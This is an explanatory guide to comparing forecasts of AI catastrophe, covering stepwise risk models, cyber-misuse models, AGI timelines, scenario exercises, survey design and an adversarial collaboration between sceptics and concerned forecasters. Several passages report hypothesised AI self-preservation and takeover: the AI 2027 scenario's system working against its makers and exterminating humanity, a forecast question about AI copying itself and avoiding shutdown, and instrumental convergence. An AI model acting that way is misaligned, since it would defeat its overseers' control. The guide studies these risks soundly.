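Listing many routes to catastrophe can just as easily bias an estimate upwards. Ten independent routes with a 3% probability each give a combined probability of about 26%.

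The reviews allow a rough check on the size of the downward bias. The superforecasters' median estimate for the whole chain was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their medians for the six steps. Some of that difference may come from multiplying medians, which doesn't necessarily give the median total. That can't explain the gap for Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, whose own steps multiply to 44% but who gave an overall probability of 65%. The bias therefore looks real, but it is far too small to explain why Carlsmith got 5% and Soares 77% from the same three steps. Their estimates differ because they disagree about AI. A policymaker who commissions a stepwise model should also ask for a direct estimate of the total, and treat a large difference between the two as a reason to question both.

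### A model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Carlsmith starts with a catastrophe that has never happened and asks what it would take. A model of misuse can start with crimes that already happen. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine such models that they built at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The attacks range from an amateur diverting invoice payments to a state stealing secrets. Each model multiplies four quantities:

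attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success = expected loss per year.

In a hypothetical example, 100 criminal groups each attack ten times a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, causing losses of $50 million a year. If AI raised each of these four quantities by only 30%, annual losses would nearly triple to about $143 million, because the increases multiply.

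The researchers first estimated the losses without AI, using police and government data, security companies' reports and past cases. To estimate the effect of AI, they picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two test sets. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They then asked experts how factors such as the number of attackers or the chance of breaking into a network would change if criminals had an AI that could solve a given task.

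The answers are matters of judgement, since no data link success at a puzzle to the number of ransomware gangs. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then estimated again. Because a single model required 50 estimates from each expert, the nine worked on only one, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and a human specialist checked for implausible answers.

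The ransomware model shows how much this substitution matters, because both humans and AI-simulated experts gave estimates for it. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the humans' figures as with the simulated ones. The other eight results rest on a method that gave far lower answers in the one case where the researchers could compare it with human judgement.

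In seven of the nine models, AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025 raised expected losses, most of all for amateur phishing. Expected losses fell in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think these falls are partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which removed the rare, very expensive attacks that had raised the average. Losses were significantly higher again for an AI able to solve every task in the two test sets. A policymaker reading the results at the end of 2026 should look first at those for this more capable AI, since the others describe AI from more than a year earlier.

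The models assume that criminals can get around an AI company's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, though they think the models can help identify which defences to prioritise.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends the reliance on judgement by noting that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants. The comparison is limited because nuclear engineers can check many of their judgements against decades of records of failed pumps and valves. Similar records may eventually exist for cybercrime, since attacks are frequent and victims can count their losses, but they can't exist for human extinction caused by AI. The SaferAI models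 also measure harm in dollars and handle rare, enormous losses badly, as their builders acknowledge, so they can't settle the disagreement about AI catastrophe.

### When human-level AI might arrive

All of these models depend on how capable AI becomes and when. Sarma and colleagues compared estimates of the arrival date in early 2026 and found that they differed by decades:

| Method | Milestone | Central estimate |
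|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI authors, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Prediction markets, early 2026 | AGI, with varying definitions | 2030s |
| Compute-based models, early 2026 | AGI, with varying definitions | 2030s |

The heads of some leading AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

The survey dates depend heavily on how the researchers interpret the question. Their median date for full automation of jobs is 69 years later than their median for machines that outperform people at every task, although such machines could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by noting that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. That can account for some delay, but seven decades seems a lot. Even for a single milestone, reframing the question moves the answer by ten to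 fifteen years.

In a prediction market, people trade on whether an event will happen by a given date, and the price moves as they react to news. Traders have a reason to be careful because they can make money by correcting a mistaken price. But the rules for deciding who wins have to be precise, so the market may forecast whether an AI will pass a list of tests, and an AI could pass them without being able to do most people's jobs.

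A compute-based model estimates how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system, then projects when someone will be able to afford it. Suppose the requirement is 10,000 times what developers use today, and the effective amount, counting better chips, bigger budgets and more efficient methods, grows fourfold each year. Developers would get there in 6.6 years. A requirement a hundred times higher would add only 3.3 years, so the date isn't very sensitive to errors in that estimate. It is more sensitive to the growth rate. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the original 6.6 years would become 13.3. The approach also assumes that more computing power will be enough, which AI researchers disagree about.

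Part of the difference between 2047 and the 2030s comes from timing, because the survey was more than two years older than the other estimates and its median was already moving earlier. Sarma and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that estimates from every method have moved earlier. But traders read the compute-based models and survey respondents read the news, so the methods are not fully independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

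The expected arrival date of advanced AI affects a risk estimate in two ways. It directly changes step 1 of Carlsmith's model, which gives a 65% chance that the systems will be feasible before 2070. Someone certain of this would use 100% instead, raising the total risk from 5.1% to 7.9%, a small change compared with the differences between the reviewers' estimates. The date can also change the later steps, because an early arrival leaves less time to learn how to control the systems. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel judged AI catastrophe by 2100 to be five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress. So a policymaker who adopts an earlier date should ask the modeller to reconsider every step.

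The risk estimate also depends on which kind of AI the date refers to. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave its power-seeking systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, but in the same project they gave AGI by 2070 only a 40% chance. Both answers can be right because the definitions differ. Using the AGI figure in step 1 would halve their risk estimate for no good reason.

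### Scenario exercises

Kokotajlo, the reviewer who gave 65%, later led the *AI 2027* scenario project. The scenario follows a fictional American company that automates its own programming in early 2027 and then most of its AI research. China steals one of its models, and by autumn, its staff have evidence that their newest system is working against them. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and its AI exterminates humanity in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, but a very small group of them ends up with enormous power.

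The scenario gives no probability for either ending, but it does raise specific questions for policymakers, such as who inside a company would see the warning signs and whether the government would hear about them. Those questions are worth answering even if the events happen five years later than in the story.

The timing did rest on quantitative models, which the authors published alongside the scenario. One of them extrapolated the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticised it in detail. In one version of the model, each doubling of the task length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then an infinite number of doublings takes

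T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T.

If the length of tasks AI can handle first doubles in four and a half months, the assumed curve has AI handling tasks of any length within 45 months, however short the tasks it can manage today. The result therefore depends mostly on the curve and little on current evidence about AI. The forecasters conceded some errors but defended the acceleration, arguing that an AI able to manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one, so later doublings should come more easily.

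Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. The team had chosen 2027 as roughly the most likely single year, which is often earlier than the median when long delays are possible. By November 2025 he was saying "around 2030", and in December the team released a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than the old one had. Many readers had taken the year in the title as the team's prediction, so they saw the revision as an admission that the whole scenario had failed. But a later date is hardly evidence about which of the scenario's two endings is more likely.

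Metaculus, a forecasting platform, tried to combine scenarios with probabilities in 2023. Its two-day AI Pathways workshop, run with the Future of Life Institute, brought together about twenty forecasters and specialists. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how suddenly AI advances and how far companies and countries cooperate. With the specialists' help, they listed developments that would make each scenario more likely, ranked them, and turned the top twenty or so into questions about possible policies. The participants then forecast the answers.

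The result is a set of conditional forecasts. For example, the median probability that more than ten organisations or countries would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards computer hardware. On average, only five or six people answered each question, so one or two different participants could have changed the result noticeably. Metaculus describes the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

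The UK Government Office for Science took a more traditional approach for the 2023 AI Safety Summit and published five scenarios for 2030. They differ in how capable AI is, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In one, AI falls short of expectations. The office gave no probabilities and said that the scenarios were not predictions. Officials can test a policy against several scenarios to see whether it works only in the future they expect, which they can't do with a single storyline such as *AI 2027*.

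Even professionals can mistake a vivid scenario for a likely one. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone. Yet the second group's estimates were on average more than three times as high, apparently because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

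One group at the Metaculus workshop wrote a storyline that shows how this could mislead a policymaker. In it, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025. Terrorists then use a similar model to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the outcry leads to a treaty banning the largest AI training runs. OpenAI did release GPT-5 in August 2025, and a reader who noticed might well have trusted the rest of the storyline more. But the treaty depends on China being at least five years behind and joining in return for access to computing power. In late 2026, the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones.

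## Checking that the estimates answer the same question

Comparing two forecasters' probabilities shows whether they disagree only if the estimates answer the same question. Before weighing or averaging estimates, a policymaker should find out what event each one covers and by what date, what the forecasters assumed, who they were, what format they had to answer in, and which average the organisers reported. These checks will resolve some apparent conflicts and reveal a few that similar numbers had hidden.

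### The event and the end date

The 2023 AI Impacts survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel both produced a median of 5%, the first for an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction and the second for AI catastrophe by 2100. The matching medians don't show agreement, because far more has to go wrong to kill everybody than to kill a tenth of humanity. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts thought AI catastrophe was four times as likely as AI extinction, and superforecasters thought it was five to six times as likely. If the survey's respondents would apply a similar ratio, their 5% for extinction corresponds to at least 20% for catastrophe, four times the panel's figure. This conversion is rough, and it fails if most respondents were thinking of a permanent loss of human power that kills few people.

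The choice of threshold also changes how far apart two groups seem to be. Experts in the tournament thought a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was about twice as likely as superforecasters did. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director put the experts' figure for extinction from any cause at 6% and the superforecasters' at 1%. A newspaper could therefore correctly report that experts put the risk six times as high as superforecasters if it meant extinction, or about twice as high if it meant catastrophe.

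When two estimates cover the same event but end in different years, assuming a constant yearly risk gives a rough conversion. If p is the probability over m years, the probability over n years is

1 − (1 − p)^(n/m).

If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert on the panel gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050, about 24 years away. At a constant yearly risk, the chance by 2100, 74 years away, would be 1 − 0.95^(74/24), or about 15%. The panel's own estimate for 2100 is 10%, so these experts evidently expect the yearly risk to fall after 2050. Policymakers should use the forecasters' own figures for each date when available, and treat converted figures as approximate.

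A later end date can greatly narrow a disagreement. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. But Rodriguez and Harris report that when the question covered the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about timing.

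That conclusion is plausible, but some of the convergence could come from the longer question covering more outcomes. It included cases where AI halves the human population and makes the survivors much worse off, which the earlier question may have excluded. Disagreement about timing also still matters to a government deciding what to do this decade.

### What the forecasters assumed

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Someone who accepts their 5% estimate but doubts that such machines will ever exist would have a lower overall estimate. That person would seem to think the machines are less dangerous than the respondents do, but may disagree with them only about whether anyone will build the machines.

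An unstated assumption can also hide a disagreement. The panel's 10% for AI catastrophe by 2100 assumes rapid progress to 2030. Suppose an adviser also says 10%, but without assuming anything, and thinks rapid progress has a one-in-five chance. If the adviser accepts the panel's 2% for all other cases, the risk x that they attach to rapid progress has to satisfy

0.2x + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10,

which makes x 42%. The adviser thinks rapid progress about four times as dangerous as the panel does, although both of them say "10%".

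The names of scenarios can mislead too. The panel's first survey, in 2025, described "slow progress" as a scenario in which, by 2030, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person about eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. Some panellists thought AI had already reached that level, while one outside critic put the chance of reaching it by 2030 well below one in a thousand. The survey offered no slower option, although respondents only had to pick the best match. The panel's 2% estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe after slow progress is therefore not an estimate for a world in which AI stalls.

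### Who answered

Different groups of experts gave different estimates of the risk of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament. AI experts put it at 3%, and nuclear and biological experts put it at 2%. Grace and colleagues quote a median of 4.75% from 15 specialists in extinction risk generally, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9% to 14%. If a briefing attributes an estimate only to "experts", it could be using any of the three.

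Experts' professions seem to matter less than people expect. When the institute compared economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists on its newer panel, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not far above the 20 or so expected by chance. The questions were about AI progress, so the groups could still differ on risk.

It also matters whether the same people answered each time. Sarma and colleagues see this as an advantage of the institute's panel, because asking the same members repeatedly can show who has changed their mind.

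### Percentages, odds and vote shares

The largest known effect of question design comes from the tournament organisers' survey of 912 college graduates. When respondents answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed respondents from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The respondents then filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

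The second set of answers was lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, which is too large a drop to reflect a change in people's views of the future. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. People answering on a percentage scale may feel that 1% is the smallest sensible answer, and people shown a list that includes lightning and presidents may be led to think of extinction as a similarly rare event.

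The lower answer isn't obviously better. Superforecasters in the tournament gave natural causes alone a 0.0043% chance of ending humanity by 2100, about 650 times the public's 1 in 15 million for all causes together. The comparison between risks changed much less with the format. Respondents rated AI extinction two-fifths as likely as extinction from any cause in the first survey and half as likely in the second. Policymakers could therefore have used either survey to rank risks, but not to establish how likely each one was.

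The organisers tested only the public, so the effect on experts is unknown. One member of the institute's staff expected it to be smaller, because most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are better at handling small probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect thousands of times smaller could matter. If answering in odds had cut the AI experts' estimate from 3% to 0.3% and left the superforecasters' at 0.38%, the experts would have ended up slightly below the superforecasters. Tournament participants also had anchors of their own, since the background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

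Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". An official who commissions a survey could at least measure how much the answer format changes the estimates by asking half the respondents for percentages and the other half for odds, with the same examples for both.

The format of a question also affects the dates people give. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents in which year machines would reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of outperforming people at every task. They gave the other half a set of years and asked how likely this was to happen by each one. The 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

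A percentage in a forecast may be a predicted vote share rather than a probability. Members of the institute's expert panel estimated what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario for AI progress as the best match for what had happened. The panel's first report, in November 2025, presented the average expert's answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader pointed out on a public forum that a predicted vote share doesn't reveal a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is compatible with a 70% or a 90% chance of victory.

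To see how far apart the two numbers can be, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability of p. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Their best prediction of the vote share is

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p).

Respondents should answer 36% if p is 23%, and an answer of 23% means that p is about 4%. Some respondents probably gave their own probability anyway, as at least one superforecaster admitted doing, so the published 23% is probably an average of answers to more than one question.

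After a second reader explained the mathematics, the institute corrected the report in early December to describe the figures as shares of panellists. It defended the question on the grounds that people in 2030 may still dispute which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the votes and score the forecasts. The mistake concerned only one of the 18 questions, and the institute argued that it did not greatly affect the findings.

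The question matters to a policymaker, though, because the panel's risk estimates depend on the pace of progress. The panel put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Moving 19 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress, the difference between 4% and 23%, therefore adds about 1.5 points to the overall risk. That is a large increase relative to the panel's estimate of 5% when no scenario is specified.

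### Wording and averages

Grace and colleagues varied the wording of their questions about extinction. Every respondent got the first question below and one of the other three.

| Outcome | Share who gave it at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction, assuming machines outperform people at every task | 38% | 5% |
| Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, caused by AI advances | 47% | 5% |
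| The same, within a hundred years | 41% | 5% |
| The same, with no time limit, caused by human inability to control AI | 51% | 10% |

The first question should logically have the highest share, because it covers the widest range of outcomes and assumes that the machines exist, but it has the lowest. Respondents to that question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, two of them good, which may have left less for the worst one.

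The last median is twice the others, although the share of respondents who answered 10% or more was only four percentage points higher than on the second question. Most people evidently answered in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. A headline that AI researchers' estimates double when the question mentions control would be based on a difference of about one respondent in 25, some of which could be chance.

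The same property can hide a real change. The median probability of extremely bad outcomes was the same in 2022 and 2023, even though researchers' answers had become noticeably less pessimistic. The mean fell, and the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance dropped from 48% to 38%. A policymaker should ask for the median, the mean and the share above some fixed level, and compare each only with its counterpart in another survey.

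### Comparing two of the studies

The Delphi study and the institute's expert panel seem to contradict each other about the next five years. The panel's median expert gives a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050. If such an event happens, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. The probability by 2031 is therefore

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16, or 16%.

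If the experts meant one in four outright and not as a share of the 62%, it would be 25%.

If each of the Delphi study's 18 risks had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues' actual averages vary, and the highest is 21.5%. Anyone who accepts them must therefore put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 21.5% or more, however closely the risks are linked.

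That is more than the panel's 16%, even though the Delphi study's threshold for deaths is a million and the panel's is 50. Any event that kills a million people also kills 50, so on deaths alone the Delphi figure ought to be lower. The two studies differ in several other ways:

| | Delphi study | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
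| Unit | Harm from one category of risk over five years | One event, from any AI cause |
| Policy assumed | No additional measures against AI risks | None stated |
| Who rated it | Experts in that category | The whole panel |
| Average | Mean | Median |

Intangible harm can explain some of the gap, but whether the estimates count losses from a single event or cumulative losses may matter as much. The Delphi wording doesn't clearly require a single event, so the $100 billion could be the sum of many small losses. Assuming slow AI progress, the panel's median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI is $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. On that path, cumulative losses would pass $100 billion well before the end of 2030 without any single huge attack, though AI would be responsible for only part of them.

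The studies also differ in what they assume about policy. Panellists could allow for whatever governments might do, while the Delphi study's main figures assume no new measures. Its second scenario, which assumes moderate efforts to reduce the risks, is probably the fairer comparison. In that scenario, the most likely catastrophes each have a 12% chance, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 12% or more. That minimum is below the panel's estimate of 16%.

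The two studies are therefore compatible if the Delphi risks are closely linked, but very hard to reconcile if the risks are independent. The main Delphi figures would then imply an overall probability of 85% or more. Intangible or accumulated harms would have to account for about 70 percentage points of that, unless the two groups of experts hold radically different views. A policymaker can reasonably reject the 85% figure. But neither study gives the chance that AI kills a million people by 2030, because the Delphi study combines deaths with financial losses and damage to institutions, and the panel counts anything above 50 deaths.

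### A template for restating an estimate

An official can put any estimate into the same form before comparing it with another:

- **Event:** what has to happen, with the threshold, and whether separate harms can add up to it
- **End date:** the year, or "none"
- **Assumptions:** the technology, the pace of progress and the policies
- **Respondents:** how many, who they were, how the organisers chose them, and when they answered
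- **Format:** a percentage, odds, a division of 100% among outcomes, or a predicted vote share
- **Result:** the number, and whether it is a median, a mean or a share of respondents

For the AI Impacts survey, the restated estimate would read: "In October 2023, 2,704 researchers who had published at leading AI venues divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, assuming that machines will one day outperform people at every task. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. The question had no end date." If a source doesn't supply one of the entries, the official should write "not stated" instead of guessing.

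## Finding out why forecasters still disagree

Some estimates still conflict after an official has restated them in the same form. The most thorough attempt to find out why is an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people with opposing views work out together why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 because participants in its 2022 tournament had failed to persuade one another. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, considered four explanations. The two sides might have misunderstood each other's arguments, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about how the world works in general, with AI as only one example.

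### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The institute expected the concerned participants to put the risk above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through a wider search for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists.

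Everyone estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse of civilisation so severe that, for a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below a million.

| | Median at the start (range) | Median at the end (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% (0.0000001% to 3%) | 0.12% (0.0001% to 2%) |
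| Concerned | 25% (4% to 65%) | 20% (2.4% to 55%) |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. By then the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group almost agreed, but they were exceptions.

Little of even this modest convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because policymakers had started to respond to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and one of the three went from 60% to 30% partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered theirs. The institute had also picked people for their extreme views, and extreme estimates tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again.

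The strict definition explains only some of the gap. The institute also asked both groups for the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32% among the concerned forecasters and 1% among the sceptics, so they disagree about much more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

### Whether they understood each other

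Some critics of the 2022 tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for worrying about AI. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The 2023 study gave each side a better chance to understand the other. Sceptics began with background reading that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

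At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Concerned participants knew that sceptics think killing everybody is very hard and distrust untested theories. Sceptics knew that the concerned group thinks nobody can yet make AI reliably pursue human goals, and that competition will make developers careless.

Ignorance of the other side's arguments therefore can't be the main cause of the disagreement. However, people can summarise an argument without understanding it well, and some participants on both sides still complained of being misunderstood. The concerned group also spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics, so the study is a better test of whether sceptics change their minds after hearing the arguments than of whether worried people do.

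It is also common for beliefs to change little in other adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run new studies together. The AI forecasters had only arguments, and a forecaster who has already heard the arguments has little reason to change their estimate.

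### What they expected by 2030

If the disagreement were about the next few years, the two sides should give similar estimates of the risk once they assume the same events happen. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 events that might matter, and the institute asked for quick forecasts on 33 of them and careful forecasts on four. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

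The event that best separated the groups was a finding, by the end of 2030, that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The finding would have to come from METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator. The concerned group's median probability for this was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%. But if it happened, the concerned group would still put the probability of existential catastrophe at 25%, and the sceptics would raise theirs only to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning whether it happens would close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of forecasters from the two groups.

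Both groups also forecast whether AI would solve one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems, by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%, so the sceptics' low risk estimates can't come simply from underrating AI. Both groups said that such a result would barely change their risk estimates. The concerned group's median was 20% if AI solved a problem and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.12% and 0.10%. Impressive AI results therefore probably won't settle the argument about extinction.

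These forecasts have limits. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, so sceptics were bound to find most questions uninformative. Participants also considered only one event at a time, and several surprises together might move them further. Nor were the answers very stable. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk after two AI disasters of increasing size was 37% when it spent about ten minutes on the question, and 17% when it spent about an hour.

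### What they expected in the longer run

Both groups expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said this would never happen.

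The sceptics had several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks may be the ones that matter most, as makers of self-driving cars have found. AI's physical skills may lag behind its mental ones, and it needs physical skills to control physical resources. People may also decide not to use the technology. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being in wide use, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

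The two groups also disagreed about what an advanced AI would try to do. The concerned group's median probability that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' median of 0.02%. For people using AI to cause extinction, the concerned group's median was 0.5%, about 17 times the sceptics' 0.03%. Most of the dispute is therefore about AI acting without human direction.

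Here the concerned group relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different aims will pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Humans could get in the way of nearly all these goals. The sceptics accepted that this could happen but saw no good reason to think it likely. They thought that few goals require killing everyone, that violence has serious downsides, and that a system trained on human writing will probably absorb some human values.

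Extending the end date to a thousand years and counting less extreme disasters brings the estimates close together. The severe outcomes in the table are extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10, all caused by AI.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any severe outcome by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
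| Any severe outcome, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any severe outcome, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any severe outcome within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' three periods add up to more than 30% because medians don't have to add up.)

Karger's view that much of the dispute is about timing needs some qualification given these figures. Counting more outcomes, while keeping the end date at 2100, cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to less than 5. Extending the period to a thousand years then cuts it to 1.3. In percentage points, however, counting more outcomes widens the gap from 20 to 27, and only extending the period narrows it, to 10.

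The sceptics don't expect AI to be harmless this century. They gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI and make life much worse by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2%. A government that wants to prevent severe harm in general faces a much smaller disagreement than one that cares only about extinction.

### What they counted as evidence

Participants agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, in a world that usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent, given how many large mammals died out after humans arrived. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) adds that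 the groups differed on how well humanity can coordinate and regulate AI, and on how resilient the world is.

One concerned participant noticed that the two sides built their estimates in opposite directions. Sceptics listed the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are four such things, each with a 50% chance. On the sceptics' approach the risk of extinction is

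0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06, or 6%.

Under the other approach, 6% is the chance of survival rather than catastrophe, so the risk is 94%. Two forecasters can therefore agree that each step has a 50% chance and still reach very different estimates of the total risk.

The groups also trusted different people. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates by 2030. If they did, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. The sceptics' estimate would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more. Most participants probably assumed that people whose judgement they trust would change their minds only for a good reason, rather than meaning that they would copy their peers.

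Rosenberg and colleagues present these differences as observations and did not test them separately. "Worldview" is partly a name for the disagreement that the other explanations did not account for. The term also covers disagreement within each group. Ten participants thought a year of 15% world economic growth before 2070 would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk and four of neither, and both groups were split. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that very powerful AI had arrived.

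### Who ended up in each sample

Other explanations concern the forecasters rather than their arguments. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the extreme case where every expert who had attended gave a higher estimate than every expert who hadn't, the published expert median would be higher than about 86% of the non-attendees' estimates. Selection could therefore account for a large part of the gap between experts and superforecasters. The organisers could settle the matter by publishing separate medians for experts who had attended a meetup and those who hadn't.

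Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title on questions that typically stay open for months, and on such questions forecasters are usually more accurate if they expect little change. If that habit misleads people about AI, choosing superforecasters selects for the error. A policymaker therefore can't determine from the meetup figures alone whether the experts' estimates are too high or the superforecasters' are too low.

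Anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen, is a weaker explanation. Both groups in the tournament saw the same list of earlier estimates, most of them 5%, and a shared anchor should pull their forecasts together. It could have widened the gap only if the experts followed it more closely than the superforecasters did, perhaps because they knew and respected the people who made the estimates. The superforecasters finished at 0.38% for extinction, less than a tenth of the most common figure on the list. If the list affected them at all, it probably raised their estimates, which would have narrowed the gap. Organisers could easily test for anchoring by withholding such a list from a random half of participants.

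Only 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted answered its 2022 survey, and about 15% answered in 2023. Critics argue that people who worry about AI have more reason to respond, so the median risk estimate would fall if everyone replied. Grace points out that respondents who had barely thought about the subject had the same median estimate as everyone else.

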